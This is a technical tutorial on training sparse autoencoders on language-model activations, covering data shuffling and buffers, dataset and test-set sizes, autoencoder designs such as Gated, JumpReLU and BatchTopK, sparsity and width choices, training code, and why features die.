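Bricken and colleagues ran their transformer on 40 million contexts (separate stretches of text) and sampled 250 tokens from each. This gave 10 billion activation vectors, which they shuffled so that each batch would draw on many contexts. They trained for 1 million steps with 8,192 vectors per batch, using about 8.2 billion vectors without repeating any. After a full shuffle, a batch contains on average fewer than one pair of vectors from the same context.

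Without shuffling, a batch of the same size might consist of 32 contexts with 256 neighbouring tokens each. Neighbouring tokens usually share a topic, a language and a format, so their vectors carry overlapping information. A formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of the cost. If a batch has N vectors, with m from each context and an average correlation of ρ between vectors from the same context, it is worth about

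N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent vectors. With ρ = 0.1, the 8,192 vectors are worth only about 309.

The lack of shuffling affects rare topics most. If a topic occurs in one context in 1,000, it is absent from about 97% of these unshuffled batches, but supplies up to 256 vectors at once when it does appear. Each shuffled batch contains about eight vectors from such contexts. Shuffling thus keeps each update from pulling the SAE towards the few documents in a batch. Taking too many tokens per context is also one of the factors that Bricken and colleagues link to dead features.

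There is little published evidence on how much shuffling is needed. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* reports a replication of the Anthropic work, mostly with 245 million tokens per run. Its author found it "very surprising" that shuffling should be important, but did not recommend dropping it.

### Storage and buffers

At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, 10 billion vectors of 512 numbers take up about 10 TB. For GPT-2 small, 8 billion MLP activation vectors of 3,072 numbers take up about 49 TB. The text that produced those 8 billion vectors takes up only 16 GB, because each GPT-2 token ID fits in two bytes. Many projects therefore store the text and compute the activations during training.

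A buffer lets the training program shuffle activations without storing them all. For GPT-2 small, a buffer with 1,024 chunks of 256 tokens holds 262,144 vectors and takes up 1.6 GB. The program fills the buffer, shuffles it and draws batches until half the vectors have been used. It then runs the model on new text to refill the empty half, and shuffles again. A batch of 4,096 contains about four vectors from each chunk, compared with 256 if whole chunks went straight into the batch. Because half the vectors remain at each refill, those from one chunk are also spread over several rounds.

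SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, provides a `mixing_buffer` function that shuffles activations arriving in sequence. The example in SAELens' *Training SAEs* streams its text and trains on the MLP output of a small model, with `hook_name` set to `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out` and `d_in` to 1,024. Training on MLP activations instead requires changing both settings, since `d_in` must equal the length of the captured vector. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs* describes a similar pipeline that can also filter out unwanted tokens. Its example uses a batch size of 4,096 and a buffer size four times as large. If that buffer held complete 256-token chunks, it would mix only 64 of them, so a larger buffer would be better if memory allows.

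For a small model, recomputing activations takes little compute compared with training the SAE. Running one token through the 12 layers of GPT-2 small takes about 170 million arithmetic operations, while training an SAE with 32,768 features on its MLP activations takes about 1.2 billion per token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs up to 16 billion operations per token, so storing the activations becomes more attractive, especially for someone who wants to train many SAEs on the same layer.

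Storage needs may also be much smaller than in the 2023 recipe. Bricken and colleagues considered it important never to repeat a vector. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov tested this in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) with 96 training runs on Llama 3.1 8B, varying the number of distinct vectors separately from the length of training. Quality improved with the number of distinct vectors up to a plateau, after which repeating the same vectors worked about as well as adding new ones. Reusing vectors reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with negligible loss in reconstruction or interpretability. The pattern also held in Qwen3 models and for several types of SAE. The same reduction would shrink the 49 TB above to between 0.8 and 6 TB.

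The training set size at which explained variance plateaus may not transfer to other models, so Koriagin and colleagues recommend finding it by experiment. They suggest training for the same number of steps on sets of different sizes and keeping the smallest set that gives close to the best explained variance. But rare features contribute little to explained variance, so a researcher looking for a rare concept has a reason to keep a larger set.

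### How much data

Bricken and colleagues used 2 million vectors for each feature in their main dictionary. Other projects have used far fewer. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) trained on 5 to 50 million vectors, which took less than an hour on a single GPU. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) used 200,000 tokens for a dictionary of 4,096 features. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used at most 420,000 tokens to train dictionaries of 114,688 features for studying spatial reasoning.

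| Source | Features | Training tokens | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 4,096 | 8.2 billion | 2,000,000 |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | 2.1 million | 136 billion | 65,000 |
| Bhalla and colleagues | 32,768 to 65,536 | 500 million | 7,600 to 15,000 |
| *FaithfulSAE* (GPT-2 small) | 12,288 | 100 million | 8,100 |
| Borobia and colleagues | 8 per dimension | 1.5 million | about 80 to 160 |
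| Mendoza-Smith | 4,096 | 200,000 | 49 |
| An and colleagues | 114,688 | 300,000 to 420,000 | 3 to 4 |

The ratio is only a rough guide. Training 32,768 features on GPT-2 small at the 2023 ratio would take 65 billion vectors, and the results on replay suggest that most of those vectors would add little.

An SAE trained on too little data mainly misses rare features. Bricken and colleagues found that features were typically active on between one in 1,000 and one in a million tokens. A feature at the rare end of this range is active about 8,000 times in 8.2 billion tokens, but only once or twice in 1.5 million. One or two examples are not enough to separate a direction from everything else in those vectors. Replaying the same tokens adds no new examples, so it didn't help with this that Borobia and colleagues went over their 1.5 million tokens between 27 and 55 times, in 20,000 steps of 2,048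 to 4,096 vectors. Bricken and colleagues also found that more data made features "sharper" and easier to interpret, although they describe this as a subjective impression.

A small training set can give high reconstruction scores if the text is narrow. The SAEs of An and colleagues explained more than 99.6% of the variance, but their training text was 2,000 task prompts per language, generated by fixed rules. Activations from such repetitive text are easy to reconstruct, so the score is not evidence that the features would work on ordinary text. Training settings copied from longer runs can also fail in short ones. An and colleagues list a learning rate that rises over the first 1,000 steps, but only 300 to 400 steps of training, so the rate would never have reached its intended value.

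### Holding out a test set

A test set shows whether an SAE has learned general directions or memorized its training vectors. If it has memorized them, its error is clearly higher on the test set than on the training set. All the vectors from a document should go in the same set. If researchers split individual vectors at random, vectors from neighbouring tokens end up in both sets, which makes the test too easy.

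The test set also has to be large enough for rare features to fire. For theirs, He and colleagues set aside 10% of their web text, about 1 billion tokens. Mendoza-Smith used 5,000 tokens and counted a feature as dead if it never fired on them. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 has about a 61% chance of never firing on 5,000 independent tokens, so a test this small can make a working feature look dead. Observing ten activations of a feature that fires once in a million tokens takes about 10 million tokens.

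## Choosing the type of autoencoder, its sparsity and its width

SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep most features inactive. For any design, the researcher also has to choose the number of features (the width) and the average number active per token (L0).

### The original loss and shrinkage

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The second term is known as the L1 penalty. Its coefficient λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity, so a larger λ gives a lower L0.

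The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be active. Take a single feature and a one-dimensional input x, so that the loss is (x − f)² + λf. Its derivative with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero at

f = x − λ/2

With x = 2 and λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest at f = 1.75, where it is about 0.94, compared with 1 at the accurate value, f = 2. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the activation too small, without making the description any sparser. Every active feature shrinks by the same amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. An input of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and anything below 0.25 becomes zero.

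Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measure shrinkage with the ratio

γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of (x̂ · x)

A γ of 1 means no shrinkage. In the example with x = 2, γ is 1.75²/(1.75 × 2) = 0.875. On the MLP activations of GELU-1L, a one-layer model similar to the one that Bricken and colleagues studied, γ was below 1 for ordinary SAEs and fell further as λ rose.

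Bricken and colleagues fix the decoder directions at length 1 so that lengthening them cannot lower the penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, which has the same effect.

A value of λ from one codebase can be badly wrong in another, because some programs sum the squared error over coordinates and others average it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) does both, summing the error in its formula and averaging it in its example code. For the 3,072 MLP activations of GPT-2 small, averaging makes the error 3,072 times smaller. With λ = 0.5, this increases the shrinkage of a lone feature from 0.25 to 768. If the vectors have an average length of about 55, as after the rescaling described earlier,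 every feature stays at zero. When the error is averaged, the equivalent of λ = 0.5 is 0.5/3,072, or about 0.00016. Templeton and colleagues also warn that their λ of 5 is meaningful only with their own normalization.

### Gated SAEs

An ordinary encoder uses one number both to decide whether a feature is active and to estimate its strength. The L1 penalty is useful for the decision but biases the estimate. A *Gated SAE* computes two numbers for each feature:

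g = W_g(x − b_d) + b_g

m = W_m(x − b_d) + b_m

f_i = ReLU(m_i) if g_i > 0, and 0 otherwise

The gate g determines which features are active, and m gives their strengths. To save parameters, each row of W_m is the matching row of W_g multiplied by a learned positive number. The gate is part of the autoencoder, so the design works whether or not the language model has gated MLPs.

The loss applies the penalty only to the gate:

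‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(g_i) + ‖x − x̂_g‖²

An on/off decision has no gradient to show which small changes would help during training. The last term solves this by requiring the gate values to produce a good reconstruction, x̂_g. That reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken gate values can't distort the dictionary. Calculating x̂_g increases the compute needed for each training step by up to 50%.

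To make the comparison fair, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more features. On the MLP activations of GELU-1L, the Gated SAEs still preserved the model's predictions better at any given L0, and their γ was about 1. The Gated SAEs also did better on the MLP outputs of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B.

The Gated SAE evidently learned better directions than an ordinary SAE, as well as correcting the strengths. When the researchers froze an ordinary SAE's directions and trained only a new scale and offset for each feature, shrinkage disappeared but most of the gap to the Gated SAE remained. Human raters found the Gated SAE's features slightly more interpretable than those of ordinary SAEs, but the difference could have been due to chance.

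Part of the gap may exist simply because ordinary SAEs often have many features with tiny activations, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that removing these activations after training might narrow the gap.

### JumpReLU

With shared rows, a Gated encoder is mathematically the same as a single linear map followed by a function called JumpReLU. If z_i is the encoder's value for feature i before any thresholding, then

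f_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold θ_i for each feature. It sets activations at or below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. An ordinary ReLU encoder can also remove weak false positives by lowering its bias, but this lowers the strong activations by the same amount.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train this design with a penalty on the number of active features:

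‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of features with f_i > 0)

When a feature doesn't overlap with any others, dropping an activation of size z adds z² to the error and removes a penalty of λ, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71, and an input of 2 passes through unchanged.

The difficulty is learning θ. On a single token, a tiny change in the threshold almost never switches a feature on or off, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly, because raising θ slightly switches the feature off on the few tokens where z was just above it. Training can estimate this effect from the tokens where z falls within a window of width ε around θ. The estimated slope of the feature's firing rate is

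−(1/ε) · (share of tokens with |z − θ| < ε/2)

If ε is 0.001 and one token in a batch of 20,480 falls in the window, the estimate is that raising θ by 0.01 would switch the feature off on about 0.05% of tokens. A similar estimate gives the effect on reconstruction error. Training with both estimates raises θ when barely active features reduce the error by less than λ, and lowers θ when they reduce the error by more.

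Replacing a useless derivative with a workable one this way is called a *straight-through estimator*. A very narrow window makes the estimate noisy because few tokens fall inside it, while a wide one biases it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that a width of 0.001 worked across models and sites after rescaling the data to an average squared value of 1.

"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs (TopK is described below) on Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 features and was trained on activations from 8 billion tokens, taken from the MLP output, the attention output or the residual stream. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than Gated SAEs and about as well as TopK SAEs or slightly better. Results were similar at all three sites. Human raters found features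 from the three kinds of SAE similarly interpretable.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more features active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. Such features tend to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 features.

### TopK and BatchTopK

With a sparsity penalty, you can only control L0 indirectly, through λ. For example, in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) used a λ of 0.004 for GPT-2 small and 0.02 for Gemma 2 2B to train JumpReLU SAEs with about 16 active features per token. Finding such values takes several training runs.

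A *TopK* SAE avoids the search by keeping the k largest encoder values on each token and setting the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d))

The main loss of a TopK SAE is just the squared error, so no penalty shrinks the feature activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, confirmed this by holding the active features and their directions fixed and searching for the feature activations that gave the best reconstruction. The search raised feature activations on average in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK ones. In their tests on the residual stream, TopK also reconstructed the model's activations better than ReLU at the same L0, and its advantage grew with width. Llama Scope used TopK for its SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B.

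A TopK SAE uses the same number of features on a simple token as on a complicated one. *BatchTopK* removes this restriction by keeping the n × k largest values in a batch of n tokens, wherever they occur. Suppose that k is 2 and the encoder gives these values for two tokens:

| | Encoder values | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Token B | 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0.5 | 1 |

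After training, a token's features should not depend on which other tokens are in the batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda therefore replace the batch-wide selection with one fixed threshold for all features, which they calculate by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches. The autoencoder then works like a JumpReLU autoencoder, except that all features share the threshold. On text unlike the training data, L0 can differ from k, so it needs to be measured again.

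In GPT-2 small, the number of active features ranged from one on some tokens, mainly the beginning-of-sequence token, to more than 80 on others. BatchTopK reconstructed the residual stream better than TopK in both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU in both models, but in Gemma it preserved the model's predictions better than JumpReLU only at the lowest L0 tested, 16.

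JumpReLU can also aim for a chosen L0. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues describe a version that replaces the penalty with

λ (L0/target − 1)²

This is zero when L0 equals the target and grows as L0 moves above or below it. He et al. set a target L0 this way for their Qwen3 SAEs, with λ = 1 and ε = 0.001.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Any pressure for sparsity can favour overly specific features. If a wide SAE has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, it can represent each mark with one active feature, without a general punctuation feature. The general feature may then disappear (feature splitting) or stop firing in the cases that specific features cover (feature absorption).

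*Matryoshka SAEs*, named after Russian nesting dolls, counter this by requiring the start of the dictionary to work on its own. The loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions:

Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m uses only the first m features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 features with m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features contribute to all five reconstructions and are the only features used in one of them, so they have to cover broad concepts. Features after the first 30,720 contribute only to the full reconstruction and can specialize. This loss doesn't make activations sparse, so it needs to be combined with a method that does, such as BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

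At an L0 of 40 on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. In a test of features for a word's first letter, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. Training took about 50% longer. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

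### Designs in use in 2026

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the state of the art, and both remain in use. In June 2026, He and colleagues chose JumpReLU for an SAE suite that covers MLP outputs, while *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues, combine JumpReLU with a penalty that prevents features from firing too often and a version of the Matryoshka loss. Google DeepMind (2025) credits the Matryoshka loss with helping SAEs detect more useful concepts.

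There is little evidence on which type works best for MLP activations. The Gated comparison used these activations, and the JumpReLU comparison used MLP outputs, but the main tests of TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs used the residual stream. BatchTopK is a sensible starting point because the researcher can set L0 directly, which makes it much easier to find a good value.

### Sweeps and scaling laws

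A sweep means training several SAEs that differ only in width and L0. For Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues trained four SAEs at each site, combining widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 with L0 targets of 80 and 160. L0 had little effect on the share of variance explained, but the higher L0 generally preserved the model's predictions better.

For the MLP activations of GPT-2 small, a first sweep could use 12,288, 24,576 and 49,152 features (4, 8 and 16 times the number of neurons), each with k = 50, 100 and 200. The nine SAEs can be trained on the same batches, so the language model processes the text only once. Training them takes about as much compute per token as training eight SAEs with 32,768 features. For MLP outputs in Gemma 3, the SAEs released by Google already provide such a sweep.

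Scaling laws describe how error falls as SAEs grow. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to TopK SAEs with n features on GPT-4's residual stream:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 corresponds to always predicting the average activation vector. The formula gives:

| Features | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
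| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 32,768 features and k = 32 as the starting point, quadrupling k reduces the error more than quadrupling the width does. The last row comes from the formula's second exponential, which doesn't depend on n. Gao and colleagues suggest that this term may reflect structure or noise that an SAE cannot capture with sparse directions. The constants apply to one model and site, and the formula fails when k approaches the length of the activation vector.

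Wider SAEs also need more training data. In GPT-2 small, the number of tokens needed for the error to stop falling grew roughly as n^0.6, where n is the width, so doubling the width required about 1.5 times as many tokens. Each token also takes twice as much compute, so the whole run takes about three times as much. Gao and colleagues note that this trend can't continue forever, because the number of training tokens per feature would approach zero.

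Templeton and colleagues instead asked how to allocate a fixed amount of compute. They measured the original loss, with λ = 5, for many combinations of width and training length on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. As compute increased, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. But about 65% of the 34 million features in their largest SAE didn't activate on any of 10 million tokens, so its useful width was much smaller than its nominal width.

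Lower error doesn't always mean a better dictionary. With unlimited width, an SAE could store a direction for every possible activation vector and reconstruct each one with a single feature, which would explain nothing. The evidence on width is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs generally did better on both reconstruction and tests of feature quality. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found that most designs often got worse on those kinds of tests as width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level. A concept missing from the dictionary is a reason to try a wider one, but lower error alone is a weak reason.

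### How the wrong L0 gives the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that L0 affects whether an SAE's features are correct. If an SAE can use fewer features than there are concepts present, it can reduce its error by mixing concepts that tend to occur together. Researchers have often treated L0 as a matter of preference, with lower values giving simpler descriptions and higher values giving better reconstructions.

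A small example without biases shows why. Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE can use only one feature per token. When both concepts are present, the vector is (1, 1), and the correct feature for A leaves a squared error of 1. Tilting that feature to (0.96, 0.28) reduces the error on these tokens to 0.46, but raises it from 0 to 0.08 on tokens with A alone. The tilt therefore lowers the total error if there are fewer than about seven tokens with A alone for every token with both, even though the feature no longer represents A correctly.

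Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data made from 50 known directions, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the directions. At an L0 of 5, it mixed them, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE given the correct directions and the same L0. Concepts that rarely occur together also became mixed, so that the feature for one contained a negative amount of the other. The researchers proved that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there.

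An L0 of 18 also produced mixed features but left many others correct, while an L0 of 5 affected every feature. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it to 11 during training worked, but starting too low and raising it did not fully repair the dictionary. Starting too high is therefore safer when the right value is unknown.

This finding weakens the comparisons between designs above, which mostly rank SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. When L0 is too low, a design can rank higher because it mixes concepts more effectively. Tests of feature quality, such as the absorption test, are less affected.

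In a real model, the correct L0 is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. They calculate

c = average of |d_i · d_j| over all pairs of features

for directions of length 1. Features that contain parts of the same concepts point in more similar directions, which raises c. For comparison, random directions in 3,072 dimensions have an average of about 0.014.

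They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. In both models, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best at *sparse probing*, which tests whether a few features are enough to classify text by a known property. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers believe most are too sparse.

A new sweep is needed before using the value of 200 on MLP activations. In one Gemma layer, c was almost flat over a wide range, so it was useful for ruling out very low values but not for finding the best one. There may also be no single best value, since an L0 that is too high for some features can be too low for others. JumpReLU may help because it has a separate threshold for each feature, and it did much better than BatchTopK at sparse probing when L0 was high.

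In other tests, SAEs also did worse when k was too low or too high. Bhalla and colleagues used artificial data in which concepts followed curves or surfaces instead of single directions. When each vector combined four concepts, SAEs captured their structure best near k = 4. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the best features for known properties improved and then worsened as k rose. A higher k also made features harder to explain by simple token patterns, so the easiest dictionary to label is not always the most accurate.

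A practical search starts by training SAEs of one moderate width at several L0 values, such as 400, 200, 100 and 50. Values at which c rises sharply are probably too low. The choice among the rest depends on how well each SAE preserves the model's predictions and detects a few concepts known to matter. Training another SAE with two or four times as many features then shows whether extra width is useful, although L0 needs to be checked again at the new width.

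| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Simple, with a well-documented run on MLP activations | Shrinks activations; λ needs tuning |
| Gated | Avoids shrinkage; beat ReLU on MLP activations | Up to 50% more compute per training step; λ needs tuning |
| JumpReLU | Separate threshold for each feature; strong results on MLP outputs | Needs a window width ε; some features fire very often |
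| TopK | Sets L0 exactly | Uses the same number of features on every token |
| BatchTopK | Sets average L0 and lets it vary by token | One threshold for all features; main tests on the residual stream |
| Matryoshka loss | Keeps general features in wide dictionaries | Slightly worse reconstruction; about 50% more training time |
| More features | Lower error; more room for rare concepts | More data and compute; more splitting and absorption |
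| Higher L0 | Lower error; less risk of mixing every feature | Harder to label; mixes features if too high |

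## Running the training and keeping features alive

Each training step reconstructs a batch of activation vectors, measures the loss and adjusts the weights. Training repeats this step up to a million times, and the loop needs only about ten lines of code. Keeping the whole dictionary in use is harder, because training no longer updates a feature that has stopped activating.

### One training run

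Before training, Bricken and colleagues set the decoder bias b_d to the *geometric median* of the activation vectors, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few huge vectors move this point much less than they move the mean. In one dimension it is the ordinary median, so the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a geometric median of 3 and a mean of 22. To find it in many dimensions, the program starts from the mean of a sample and repeatedly takes a weighted average, weighting each vector by 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate.

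The decoder directions start as random vectors of length 1. Bricken and colleagues also drew the encoder weights at random, but Gao and colleagues copied each decoder direction into the matching encoder row, so that each feature starts out responding to the direction it adds to the reconstruction. This substantially reduced the reconstruction error. Training still adjusts the encoder and decoder weights separately. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar decoder directions develop encoder rows that tilt away from each other, which helps the encoder distinguish the features.

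This code runs the training steps for an SAE with an L1 penalty. Each row of `W_d` is one decoder direction.

```python
for step, x in enumerate(batches):
    f = torch.relu((x - b_d) @ W_e.T + b_e)
    x_hat = f @ W_d + b_d
    error = ((x - x_hat) ** 2).sum(-1).mean()
    loss = error + lam * f.sum(-1).mean()
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss.backward()
    with torch.no_grad():
        W_d.grad -= (W_d.grad * W_d).sum(-1, keepdim=True) * W_d
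    optimizer.step()
    with torch.no_grad():
        W_d /= W_d.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
    last_fired[(f > 0).any(0)] = step
```

In the 2023 run, each batch `x` held 8,192 vectors. Bricken and colleagues averaged the squared error over their 512 neurons instead of summing it, so their λ would have to be 512 times larger in this code.

The optimizer is Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It moves the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second.

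The first `no_grad` block removes the part of the gradient that would only lengthen or shorten a decoder direction. If g is the gradient for direction d_i, the code replaces it with

g − (g · d_i) d_i

For d_i = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (1, 0), the result is (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to d_i. The second `no_grad` block resets every direction to length 1, which undoes any change in length. But if the part of the gradient parallel to d_i were left in, it would still enter Adam's running averages and distort later steps. Bricken and colleagues report that removing it gave a small but real reduction in loss.

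The reset is still necessary after removing the parallel part of the gradient, because perpendicular steps also increase the length. A perpendicular step of 0.1 from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.1), which has a length of 1.005, and such increases add up. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda (2023) reports that the code removed the parallel part but mistakenly never reset the lengths, which may have affected the other results.

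The last line of the loop records when each feature last fired. It also helps to log the squared error, L0, the share of dead features, a histogram of feature densities and the loss recovered every few thousand steps. An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when most of its dictionary is unused. For example, Nanda's SAE recovered 92% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, although about 60% of its features almost never fired.

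### A later recipe

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuits Updates* how Anthropic's recipe had changed by January 2025. They had not tested every choice separately, and offer the recipe as a starting point. In the table, m is the number of features.

| Setting | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | L1 | tanh |
| Sparsity coefficient λ | Constant | Rises from zero over the whole run |
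| Batch size | 8,192 | 32,768 |
| Steps | 1 million | Depends on scaling laws |
| Learning rate | Constant, chosen by a sweep | 0.0002 by default, falling to zero over the last 20% |
| Decoder directions | Length 1 | Any length, with the length included in the penalty |
| Starting b_d | Geometric median | Zero |
| Starting encoder biases | Random | Each feature fires on a share 10,000/m of vectors |
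| Dead features | Resampling | Small penalty on inactive features |

The tanh penalty is λ Σ tanh(4 f_i ‖d_i‖). It levels off as activations grow, so it comes close to counting active features instead of adding up their strengths. For a direction of length 1, the penalty is 0.999λ at an activation of 1 and λ at an activation of 10, so shrinking a strong activation barely lowers it.

In this recipe, the starting biases make each feature fire on about 10% of vectors, so about 10,000 of the 98,304 features fire per vector. The sparsity penalty starts at zero, which lets the features learn useful directions before the penalty begins to switch them off. L0 therefore falls throughout the run and is only meaningful at the end.

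Feature activations are hard to compare when their decoder directions have different lengths. After training, you can divide each direction by its length and multiply the feature's encoder row, encoder bias and threshold by that length, which leaves the reconstructions unchanged.

In a similar recipe from June 2026, He and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on Qwen3 activations, including MLP outputs, with batches of 20,480 and a learning rate of 0.0002. They raised the learning rate from zero over the first 1,000 steps and phased in the sparsity loss over the first 2,000. They also switched off Adam's running average of the gradient (β1 = 0), so each update's direction depends only on the current batch. With the more common β1 of 0.9, Adam keeps moving a feature's weights for some steps after the feature stops firing.

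The best learning rate depends on the number of features, n. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training converged was proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling n halves that rate. In GPT-2 small, the best rate for MLP activations was within a factor of two of the best rates at other sites. Bricken and colleagues found that lower rates gave a lower loss and more real features if training was long enough.

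Adam also adds a constant, ε, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If a weight's typical gradient is 10⁻⁸ and ε has its usual value of 10⁻⁸, the weight moves only half as far as it should. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem because averaging over a batch made their gradients very small. They used an ε of 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would reduce the step in this example by only 6%.

### What a run costs for GPT-2 small

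GPT-2 small has 3,072 MLP activations per layer, so an expansion factor of 32 gives 98,304 features. The encoder and decoder matrices each have 3,072 × 98,304 weights, or about 302 million. Together they have about 604 million, nearly five times as many as GPT-2 small itself.

Each training step involves six large matrix products. Two of them compute the feature activations and the reconstruction. The other four compute gradients for the decoder weights, the feature activations, the encoder weights and b_d. For each activation vector, a product takes one multiplication and one addition per matrix entry, which is about 604 million operations. The total for a billion vectors is

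6 × 604 million × 1 billion ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 10 hours. Running GPT-2 small to produce the activations adds about 5%. By the same calculation, the 2023 run with 4,096 features took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, although it used eight times as many vectors.

Memory can be a tighter limit than time. With 32-bit numbers, the weights, their gradients and Adam's two running averages take up 9.7 GB. A batch of 8,192 vectors produces 805 million feature activations, which take up another 3.2 GB.

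Most of the arithmetic in SAE training multiplies by zero, because only a few features are active on each vector. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU code that skips the zeros in every product except the encoder's, which must be computed in full to find the active features. This can make training up to six times faster, but writing such code is worthwhile mainly for very wide SAEs.

### Why features die

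If a feature's activation is zero on every vector in a batch, small changes to its encoder row, encoder bias or decoder direction don't affect the ordinary loss, so the gradients for these parameters are zero and cannot revive the feature. Changes to the shared bias b_d can revive it, as can changes to competing features in a TopK SAE, but neither is reliable.

A feature counts as dead if it has not activated within a chosen window of training. Bricken and colleagues used a window of 12,500 steps, or about 102 million vectors, while Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens. A shorter window, like a smaller test set, makes more rare features look dead.

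Bricken and colleagues list several causes of dead features: a learning rate that is too high, batches that are too small, repetitive data, too many training steps and the choice of optimizer. A sparsity penalty that is too strong can also kill features. Nanda's first few SAEs had almost no live features because λ was too high.

A feature can also be dead before training starts. At initialization, a feature's encoder value is the dot product of its encoder row with the activation vector. If the activation vectors have a large mean μ, the row's dot product with μ adds the same constant for every token, and this constant can outweigh the part that varies between tokens. When it does, features that point away from μ never fire, and features that point along it fire on every token.

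Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the problem with the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. They derive the share of features whose encoder values are negative on every vector in a sample:

share = Φ(−C/γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for a sample of 100,000 vectors. The formula gives about 0.001% for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15. In TopK SAEs, many more features die because their activations never rank among the k largest.

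Starting b_d at the geometric median removes most of this offset. In the protein model ESM3, centring the activations reduced the share of features that were dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero. Training b_d to match the mean can take far too long. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps. Conerly and colleagues could start b_d at zero because they set each encoder bias from data, which also compensates for the mean.

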